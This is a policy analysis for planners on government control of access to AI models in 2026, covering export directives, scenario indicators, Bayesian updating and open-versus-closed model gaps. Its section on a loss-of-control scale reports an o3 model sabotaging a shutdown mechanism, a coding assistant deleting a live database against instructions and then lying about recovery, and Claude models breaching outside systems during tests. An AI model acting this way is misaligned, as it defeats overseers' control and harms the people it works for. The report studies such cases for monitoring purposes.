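The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down over the limits the company wanted on military use. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Defense Department's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

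The designation does not stop the public from using Claude. If anything, it restricts the government's own access, which is the opposite of what happens in Take-Off. The appeals court's reasoning could matter more in the long run, because every developer of a closed model can influence that model. A military that took this reasoning seriously would want to hold the weights of any model it depended on. That would give the state custody of the model without necessarily changing which civilians could use it.

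### China's controls and the allies' reactions

China had already been controlling releases for three years. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The measures do not cover models offered only abroad. In effect, China requires approval before such services are released to people in China, but barely restricts people in countries such as Brazil or Kenya from downloading Chinese open-weight models.

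Those downloads limit what Washington can achieve. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark, Quartz reports. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, expects American restrictions to push developing countries further towards open models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

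In June, allies lost access to the two models because the directive made no exception for them, and Axios reports that this weakened their cyber defences. French President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the sidelines of the G7 summit in Evian. But according to RUSI, the leaders' meetings with Trump and the AI companies did not cover the directive and produced nothing conclusive.

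RUSI argues that the cut-off strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and infrastructure that a country controls itself. The European Commission announced a package to build up European AI and cloud computing, and a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced a plan for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Officials and companies must have been preparing both for some time, so they are poor evidence of how allies reacted to the directive. A ministry moving an existing system off an American model because of the directive would be better evidence.

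The EU also claims access to developers' models, though for a different purpose. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The main difference, according to RUSI, is that the EU published its powers in advance, whereas the American threshold is classified and outsiders cannot see the criteria.

### Is this licensing?

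The administration's case rests mainly on the risk of hacking. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a summary supporting the June order, warns that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. If that is right, it makes sense to let the government and the operators of power grids and banks use a new model first. Jailbreaks are also much easier to deal with if officials find them before hundreds of millions of people can use the model. The GPT-5.6 review is the administration's best example, since it took less than two weeks and led to changes.

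Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Lawfare), treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of June, when a company needed a written waiver from Lutnick to serve particular customers. It fits the framework alone less well, because a company can decline to take part. Together, though, the waiver requirement and the framework leave companies unsure what would happen if they declined. RUSI similarly calls the directive a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

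Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. The court in California thought this harm had already occurred in Anthropic's case. RUSI worries more about companies negotiating with Washington one at a time. A firm that officials have just blacklisted is in a weak position to refuse a request, while a firm on good terms with them can turn early government access into a commercial advantage.

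Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this should happen through a law with a fair and transparent process. The dispute is therefore more about who can check how the state uses this power than about whether the state should have it. There is some justification for keeping the hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But those risks don't explain why officials won't say who can become a trusted partner or how a company could appeal.

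Restricting new models also leaves older ones available. RUSI gives the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and its own software.

### How 2026 compares with Take-Off

GO-Science's Take-Off is the closest published match, because in it the US government uses the best systems first and decides when others get them.

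| | Take-Off | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | After 2029 | June and July 2026 |
| Trigger | Superhuman AI and a race with China | A jailbreak, and fear of AI-assisted hacking |
| Instrument | A partnership that merges the leading companies | An export-control letter, informal requests and a voluntary framework |
| Government's own access | First use of each new system | Up to 30 days' early access if the company agrees |
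| Allies | Five Eyes members wait several months, but less than the public | No exemption from the directive; only American firms on the June list |
| Public | About six months behind | 19 days without Fable 5 and a 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 |
| Reversibility | Lasting, and possibly stricter by 2040 | Controls lifted after 18 days, with early government testing still in place |

The biggest surprise for the scenario writers is how minor a problem led officials to intervene. No one had reported a victim of the Fable 5 jailbreak, and older models could do what had alarmed officials. In the published scenarios, governments usually step in after a frightening accident or when AI is about to decide who dominates the world. CFG assumed that governments would not make AI a top security priority until it could automate its own research, but officials cited hacking as their reason for intervening in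 2026. Planners should write at least one scenario in which a fairly minor technical finding leads a government to cut off access.

The instrument fits the Cairo Review's "soft nationalization" better than it fits Take-Off. By mid-June Washington had reached the second of soft nationalization's three stages, in which the government sets conditions on particular releases and users. MIRI's US National Project also begins with tighter export controls, but its later steps, in which the government absorbs the developers, did not happen in 2026.

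The June shutdown was closer to a product recall than to exclusive state access, because the directive took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including American cyber defenders. The 30-day preview in the executive order is more like exclusive access, but on a much smaller scale. If task lengths keep doubling every three months, a 30-day head start would mean the government's systems could handle tasks about 25% longer than the public's could, compared with four times as long in Take-Off.

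GO-Science may have been too optimistic about how allies would be treated. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British customers lost access to the model three days after its release, along with everyone else, despite the UK's membership in Five Eyes. In October it was still unclear whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. A British planner using Take-Off should try a version in which the UK waits as long as the general public for access.

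The quick restoration is the main reason not to treat 2026 as the beginning of Take-Off. Officials named a problem, Anthropic fixed it, and customers got the model back, roughly as happens when a regulator grounds an aircraft. But the fix was imperfect, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The ban ended because officials accepted a filter that worked more than 99% of the time. Had they insisted on 100%, they might never have lifted it. The cut-off also lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show whether officials could sustain a longer one, since few customers had time to move to a Chinese model and Anthropic could survive the lost sales.

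## Choosing indicators and weighing what they show

The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 is consistent with more than one scenario. It could have been an early step towards lasting state control of access, or a safety scare that officials and the company resolved in under three weeks. Planners use indicators to tell such scenarios apart while there is still time to prepare. Indicators are observable events that are more likely in one scenario than in another.

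### Deriving indicators from scenarios

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the use of indicators to the Cold War, when American analysts tried to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. AI planners mostly have to start from scratch. GO-Science asks departments using its 2030 scenarios how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure, but it does not list answers. The three annexes to the GO-Science report cover capability trajectories, the evidence for each uncertainty and the changes since the last edition.

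A department can build its own list of indicators by asking what would have to happen before each scenario could come about. It then keeps the events that outsiders can observe, that would happen early enough to be useful, and that would be unlikely in the other scenarios.

Three simple futures for 2030 differ in who controls access to AI models. Under company-run access, developers do; under state-gated access, governments do; and under open diffusion, open-weight models are so good that nobody really can. To run a lasting queue for the best models, a government would need to see them before release, have some leverage over the companies, and be able to tell permitted users from everyone else. The open-weight alternatives would also have to be clearly worse. Each of these conditions suggests an indicator to watch.

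| Possible indicator of state-gated access | Can outsiders see it? | When would it appear? | Unlikely in the other two futures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government delays a public release | Usually | Early | Yes |
| Developers start checking customers' nationality | Yes | Early | Partly, since companies may also do this to enforce sanctions |
| The best open-weight developers stop publishing | Yes | Early | Unlikely in open diffusion, quite possible under company-run access |
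| Officials privately decide to reserve a model | No | Early | Yes |
| A law requires a licence for each customer | Yes | Late | Yes |
| Models improve on a standard benchmark | Yes | Early | No |

The private decision would be the best evidence, but a planner can only look for signs of it, such as a government hiring people to vet customers. The licensing law would be nearly conclusive, but by the time it appeared, a hospital might have only weeks to find another model. The benchmark gain would not help a planner tell the three futures apart, because models would improve in all of them.

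Indicators also need precise wording. "A government delays a release" is too vague unless the planner has settled how long the delay must be, what date it is measured from, and whether a non-binding request counts. CFG's yes-or-no tests for its nine parameters are a good model.

*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of a technique for intelligence analysts, recommends making a separate list of indicators for each scenario and regularly reviewing all the lists. People who disagree about the future can then argue about shared criteria instead of each other's judgement. This works best if they write the lists before the events, because almost any news can seem to fit a favourite scenario afterwards.

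The lists should also include evidence against each scenario. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* advises paying particular attention to anything that makes one hypothesis less likely than the others. For state-gated access, such evidence might be a government allowing a model it has criticised to go on sale on schedule.

### Triggers and lead time

A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a planner reviews a plan or begins an action. For example, if the indicator is the length of a government-imposed delay, a planner might decide to review contracts when any frontier release waits more than 14 days. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days in the summer of 2026, which would not have met this trigger. The planner would still have had reason to review the contracts, because a 13-day delay raises nearly the same concern as one just over the threshold.

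Leading indicators appear before the change that a planner cares about, and lagging indicators appear during or after it. A fall in the number of foreign customers is a reliable lagging indicator of a cut-off, but by then the customers already know they have lost access. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to carry out the plan. If a health service needs nine months to move its triage system to another model, a law that takes effect in six months comes too late to trigger the move.

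The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sorts policies in a similar way. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Job policies can wait for measurable changes in employment and wages, but governments need years to set up retraining and benefit schemes, so these have to be in place before the changes appear.

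Experts disagree about whether triggers should work automatically. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to adopt "if-then" rules that bring in stricter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions without a further decision. Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once AI reaches them, and that the response needs to fit the circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

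That last observation could also support automatic triggers, since officials who had committed themselves beforehand would have found the milestones harder to ignore. Xavier does not test the proposal, so there is little evidence either way. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic and let people decide how to respond.

### How far one event should move a planner

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a planner gives company-run access a 50% chance, state-gated access 30% and open diffusion 20%. A government then delays a model's public release. The planner estimates how likely such a delay would be within a year in each future.

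| Future | Before | Chance of a delay in this future | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run access | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 21% |
| State-gated access | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Open diffusion | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% |

To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a delay in that future, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.24.

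The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the event in one future divided by its chance in another. A delay is six times as likely under state-gated access as under company-run access, so the odds of state-gated relative to company-run access rise sixfold, from 3 to 5 to 18 to 5. Likelihoods of 6% and 1% would have the same effect on those odds as 60% and 10%, so a planner only needs to know how much more common delays are in one future than in another.

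Suppose a new model does much better on a benchmark, and the chance of this was 0.90 under company-run access, 0.90 under state-gated access and 0.85 under open diffusion. The probabilities of the three scenarios become about 51%, 30% and 19%. The result barely helps us predict who will control access, though it might be very important for science or jobs.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, puts the same idea into a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Analysts read across each row to judge the evidence's "diagnosticity", or how well it separates the hypotheses. They can drop a row if all its cells look alike, however dramatic the event was. The matrix needs no numbers, so it helps when a team agrees that a delay points towards state control but not on whether the ratio is three or ten.

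Quiet periods are also evidence. If a year passes without a delay, the likelihoods are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95, and the chance of state-gated access falls from 30% to 16%. Planners who log every intervention but no quiet periods will gradually come to overestimate that chance.

The arithmetic can make guesses look more precise than they are. If the chance of a delay under company-run access were 30% instead of 10%, the same event would raise the probability of state-gated access to only 53%. The 30% figure is easy to defend after 2026, because the US government withdrew access to a model over a fairly narrow flaw and then restored it. A planner should try several plausible ratios and check whether the conclusion still holds.

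The calculation also assumes that one of the three futures is right. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and the probabilities will add up to 100% even if the true future isn't on the list. The total of the products is a partial check. Here it was 0.24, so the planner had thought a delay fairly likely. If the total for an event is 0.01, the planner should suspect a missing scenario before working out which of the existing ones has gained.

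### Counting one event twice

A newspaper reports the delay on Monday, and a think tank's newsletter describes it on Tuesday, citing the newspaper. Once the newspaper had printed the story, the newsletter would probably have repeated it in any of the three futures, so the newsletter's likelihood ratio is close to one and the probability of state-gated access should stay at 75%. If the planner instead treats the two reports as separate signals and applies the same likelihoods again, that probability rises to 95% and the probability of company-run access falls to 4%, with no new evidence to justify the change.

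A second report of the same delay is useful if there was doubt about the first. For example, an official letter confirming an anonymous tip makes it more likely that the delay happened, but the two reports are still evidence of only one delay.

Separate events with a common cause are harder to weigh. Within two weeks of the Anthropic directive, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and alarm about hacking was behind both interventions. Once the first had happened, the second became more likely in every future. Suppose its chance was then 50% under company-run access, 80% under state-gated access and 40% under open diffusion. The probability of state-gated access would rise from 75% to about 83%, much less than the jump to 95%.

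The RAND review is open to the same objection. Sarma and colleagues give weight to the shift towards earlier dates for human-level AI because independent methods agree on it, but they later warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. The agreement is still some evidence for earlier dates, but weaker evidence than if the methods were fully independent.

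### RAND's triggers and late 2026

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress. One is AI that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They wrote in early 2026, when both still looked some way off.

The software trigger has now been met under most interpretations. GO-Science's figures imply a doubling time of about three months. At that rate, the 12-hour tasks of February 2026 would have become 96-hour tasks, or more than two working weeks, by November. Completed projects support this projection. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November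 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team, and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

A planner should treat the trigger as met, although a sceptic could object that a supervised project isn't autonomous. Sarma and colleagues don't specify how often a person may step in, or how reliably the AI must succeed. But the trigger was only meant to prompt a review of assumptions, which takes little effort, so a planner needn't settle what counts as autonomous first.

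Whether the research trigger has been met depends even more on the measure. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing that October. But Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, according to the company's post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026). The second measure is closer to what Sarma and colleagues meant, because research includes deciding what to try. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-invented training method it had not seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

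The research trigger has probably not been met, but Claude's share at Anthropic was under 1% in February, and one more doubling from August's figure would take it past half. Crossing that line would not prove that progress was about to explode because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace.

The review also lists five things to monitor: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing power, and capabilities that affect national security. Some of its early-2026 assessments were soon out of date. It placed models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September. It also said models had limited ability to carry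 out complex security operations on their own, but on 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run.

The economic indicator, productivity growth, has barely moved. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. A government that watched only productivity would have concluded that little had changed.

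Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading developers released major new models. The annual International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates in 2025 to keep up. Sarma and colleagues anticipated this speed. They consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend following many imperfect signals in close to real time, more like a trading firm than a technology forecaster.

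Access to models changed just as fast. Xavier suggests reviewing AI governance on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. A ministry that checked on 1 April and 1 July 2026 could have missed the whole shutdown of Fable 5, which had not yet launched at the first review and was back online at the second.

The review acknowledges that faster monitoring helps only if there is time to adjust to the evidence. If AI reaches human level within a few years, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is clear, and many of the institutions the review recommends would not be ready. Indicators are therefore least useful in the fastest scenarios, where planners should rely more on preparations already in place.

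GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the review's text. The human researchers supplied the outlines, checked the facts and revised the drafts, and each co-author separately checked every reference. They found invented citations, outdated information and overconfident summaries. They noticed no consistent bias in the errors but accept that the models may share blind spots. This matters because the review assesses the progress of the three companies that made the models, among others. The disclosure is unusually frank, and because the review synthesizes published work, readers can check its claims against the originals. Its triggers are best used as examples to make more precise.

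### Turning many signals into one status

A minister won't read a hundred incident reports. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose a single scale for rating the danger that people lose control of an AI system. They distinguish indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

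There are seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The scale then converts all the evidence into one of six levels.

| Level | What puts AI at this level |
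|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
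| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The template is a public scale like Britain's terrorism threat levels. Its main advantage is that engineers and ministers can agree beforehand what "severe" means and prepare a response for it.

The definitions need tightening, though, because the scale doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all four main conditions for Level 4. In one of the think tank's own cases, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at Level 2, but it also meets three of the Level 4 conditions, because it combined three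 indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable harm.

Another problem is that some later incidents fit both Level 1, which is for tests, and Level 2, which is for real use. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The levels also set no time limit on evidence. The world could return to Level 0 only if there were no indications even in research, and researchers have already published plenty. Counting only evidence from the past twelve months would let the level fall when things improve. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to state the current level, so readers can't see how they would settle these cases. They also acknowledge that systems may already be in use on a large scale by the time the world reaches Level 4.

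Planners could write a similar scale for access to AI models. They should rank its levels by how many users lose service and for how long, rather than by how much power the state has taken. They should always publish the reasons for a level along with it. "Level 3" could mean that one large country has cut off foreigners or that five small ones have begun to license models, and people would need to prepare differently for each.

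### How monitoring fails

When an event is rare, a larger share of alarms are false. The planner in the earlier example started at 30% for state-gated access. One who started at 5%, with 75% for company-run access and 20% for open diffusion, would reach only 26% after the same delay, so about three in four alarms would be false. Long lists of indicators also produce more false alarms. If a team watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 64%. Waiting for two indicators cuts that chance to 26%, but the team will be slower to react to a real change.

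Analysts who have raised a few false alarms may stop raising alarms at all. A CIA paper on anticipating sudden change lists reasons for this reluctance, including fear of crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group and annoying superiors. Stating a probability helps, because an analyst who puts the chance of a cut-off at 26% isn't proved wrong if the cut-off never comes.

Indicators also lose their value when somebody has a reason to influence them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Benchmarks are the standard example. When researchers removed answer options from a widely used knowledge test, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing ones 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the test in training. Meta entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the model people could download.

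Governments can do the same with indicators of control. If allies watch for formal licences, officials can make informal requests instead and call the result voluntary. A delay can go unrecorded if the developer never announces a release date. Measuring the outcome is safer, such as the number of days between a government's first use of a model and the public's, as is using several indicators that would be hard to manipulate at the same time.

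Much of the best evidence is known only inside AI companies, including how many experiments AI agents run and which research problems people hand over to them. Sarma and colleagues want developers to record such information in standard formats that they could later share with regulators. They acknowledge that a company might hesitate to be the only one sharing, since this could help its rivals or invite regulation.

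Secrecy also makes a lack of reports harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a year without a delay lowered the chance of state-gated access from 30% to 16%. If only half of all delays become public, a year without a *reported* delay should lower it only to 24%. This adjustment matters in the United States, where the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified and the testing framework is unpublished.

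The last failure is organisational. Xavier wants senior officials to approve the thresholds for escalation and fund the monitoring. Sarma and colleagues think agencies rarely build forecasts into their planning unless senior people direct them to. GO-Science asks what "we" would need to monitor but doesn't specify who "we" are. Each indicator needs a named person to check it, a date for the next check and someone with authority who has agreed to hear the result. A hospital's first sign of trouble may be a nationality clause in its supplier's new terms of service, and the person who reads those terms probably works in procurement and has never seen the scenarios.

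## Reading the indicators of state control at the end of 2026

By December 2026 there was good public data on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and on where the world's AI chips are. There was hardly any on how long a government uses a model before the public gets it, which is the main difference between Take-Off and the other scenarios.

### The gap between open and closed models

GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario requires this gap to reach about 18 months by 2030, while Open Frontier requires it to stay narrow. The latest reading is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts models from different years on a common scale and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached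 93 days earlier.

That number goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open model. It was 64 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A planner who checks only on release days will therefore see a smaller gap than one who checks just before the next release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging the gap across every day in a period. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can finish.

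The choice of test makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required the open model to score higher, its estimate of the gap would rise from four months to six. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model from April, about eight months behind the American leaders. Its tests included two benchmarks with questions that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's figure gives about six months, which is still only a third of the gap the Transformation Economy assumes.

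Hacking should be considered separately because it was Washington's reason for intervening. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range because the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap in October for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

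In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi attacked them about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using in June, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone with enough hardware could then download a model about as good at these attacks, which makes access to this ability harder to ration.

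All these gaps are measured against closed models that outsiders can test. If the US government held back the best American models for six months, the measured gap would shrink, because open models would be catching up with older closed models. A narrow gap is therefore evidence for Open Frontier only if closed models are still being released on time.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on Chinese developers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, the gap would nearly double immediately without any change in what closed models can do. Planners should record both the overall gap and the gap for American models.

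The readings do not suggest that the gap is growing towards 18 months. Epoch AI's estimate has risen slightly from an average of three months for 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's has shrunk. The figures come out quickly after a model's release, within days for Raschka's and usually within a month or two for the government tests.

### Delayed and limited releases

In Take-Off, the public is about six months behind the frontier. The date of a public release is easy to find, but developers and officials rarely disclose when a government first used the model.

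The known waits of 2026 are poor substitutes. GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted 13 days, but that is counted from when selected companies got the model, and officials may have had it earlier. If they had used it for the full 30 days that the June order allows, the public would have waited 43 days, about a quarter of the delay in Take-Off. The 19 days without Fable 5 were an interruption, since the public had already used the model for three days.

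A company's own caution can also lengthen the wait. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April, and a planner who only counted days would mistake that decision for state control. Access can be unequal even when there is no wait. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, but the public version had stricter safeguards.

Interventions are easier to count. In 2026 officials limited the distribution of four models (Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6) in three known interventions, all of which began before July. Each became public within days or weeks, but there may have been others. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and outsiders can't tell from the dates whether a government review delayed either release.

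The count will also rise if developers simply release more models, so the share of frontier releases affected is a better figure to follow.

Some evidence points the other way. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer but decided against it, and a major American developer returned to publishing weights. Amazon did the same with Ergo on 1 December. An administration preparing a lasting queue for the best models would have had reason to discourage both releases.

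### Terms offered to allies

In Take-Off, the other Five Eyes countries get limited access to models some months before the public does. To find out whether this is happening, a planner has to piece together ministers' statements, customer lists and companies' terms of service, some of which are never published.

In May ORF Middle East, a think tank, reported that no company outside the US had been publicly named as a member of Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Germany's central bank had called for European access to Mythos. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access and should not count on getting every frontier model early. By July, foreigners could use Fable 5 again on the same day as Americans, so the difference in access had disappeared for ordinary customers.

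Britain has had some access to models that Singapore lacked. AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring and has since tested Mythos 5. This looks a little like the queue in Take-Off, but AISI may have earned its place through skill at testing rather than through an alliance. Letting a government laboratory use a model to attack a simulated network also does not help a British bank that wants to repair its own software.

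Allies can also get access to models late for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy, such as a shortage of computing power or a developer's decision to delay its European launch because of EU rules.

### National shares of computing power

The best-known figures come from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose preliminary report in July gives the US 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The qualification easily gets lost. For example, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) uses the phrase "most powerful AI computing capacity", which doesn't make clear which computers are counted.

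Epoch AI's newer and broader series tracks AI chips through customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data, puts the US share of new capacity at 78% for the first half of 2026 and China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18%. Counting chips instead of computing power would therefore make China's share look almost twice as large.

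The customs figures came out about four months after the period they cover, and they miss smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Outside counts of data centres miss far more. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so large sites Epoch AI was tracking in July made up roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power.

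Even a perfectly accurate figure would be weak evidence about access. A large American share gives Washington the means to ration AI, but the share would be the same if American companies sold freely to everyone. The location of chips is also an imperfect guide to who controls them, since an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the Gulf's share.

### Ownership stakes and market odds

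The US government did not take over any AI developer in 2026, so nothing like the partnership in Take-Off exists yet. A government purchase of shares in a developer would probably become public within days, at least if the shares were listed. This indicator is easy to misread, because a tiny stake with a veto over releases would matter more than a 10% stake without one, so planners should record the rights that come with the shares.

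Governments can gain influence over AI companies without owning shares in them. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper (Bego, 2026), describes AI companies moving closer to the armed forces through contracts. Bego also warns that investors increasingly doubt whether spending on AI will pay off, and that governments may come under pressure to support the market. A rescue after a crash could leave a government owning much of an AI company it did not want to control.

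Forecasting markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, could give a running estimate of the chance of nationalisation or licensing. Prices are available immediately, but they depend on how the contract is worded. A contract on whether Congress will pass a licensing law would have paid nothing in June 2026, even though Anthropic needed written permission to serve particular customers at the time.

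Low market odds on distant events are especially unreliable. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if there is no nationalisation within two years costs 95 cents. The buyer earns about 2.6% a year, so someone who can get 4% from government bonds has no reason to buy it, even if they are certain there will be no nationalisation. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, a quoted 5% chance of nationalisation may mean that traders think the chance is close to zero. The table has no figure for market odds, and a planner who adds one should record the question's exact wording and closing date along with the price.

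### The combined reading

| Indicator | What the scenarios imply | Latest reading | Which scenario it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between open and closed models | About 18 months by 2030 in the Transformation Economy; narrow in Open Frontier | 93 days on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka; six to seven months for hacking in October, according to Barry | Open Frontier |
| Wait between government and public use | A public lag of about six months in Take-Off | Unknown; GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days, ending in July 2026 | None clearly, but far short of Take-Off on what is known |
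| Frontier releases limited at a government's request | All of the most advanced systems in Take-Off | Four models in three interventions between April and June 2026, from company statements and news reports | Take-Off, weakly |
| Terms for allies | Five Eyes ahead of the public in Take-Off; access sometimes tied to alignment in the Transformation Economy | No foreign Glasswing member named by May 2026, according to ORF Middle East; equal access to Fable 5 from July | Mixed |
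| Government stakes in AI companies | A partnership in Take-Off; private ownership until at least 2030 in the Transformation Economy | No takeover of an American developer in 2026 | Any except Take-Off |
| Shares of computing power | No figures given, but American companies lead in Take-Off and the Transformation Economy | US 72%, China about 10% of deliveries since 2022, published in November 2026 by Bogaart and colleagues | Take-Off or the Transformation Economy, weakly |
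| Market odds on nationalisation or licensing | High before 2030 in Take-Off | No figure | None |

Some rows in the table share evidence, so they should not be counted as independent signals. The June directive accounts for much of the evidence on both limited releases and allies, and the estimates of the open-closed gap use many of the same models and benchmarks.

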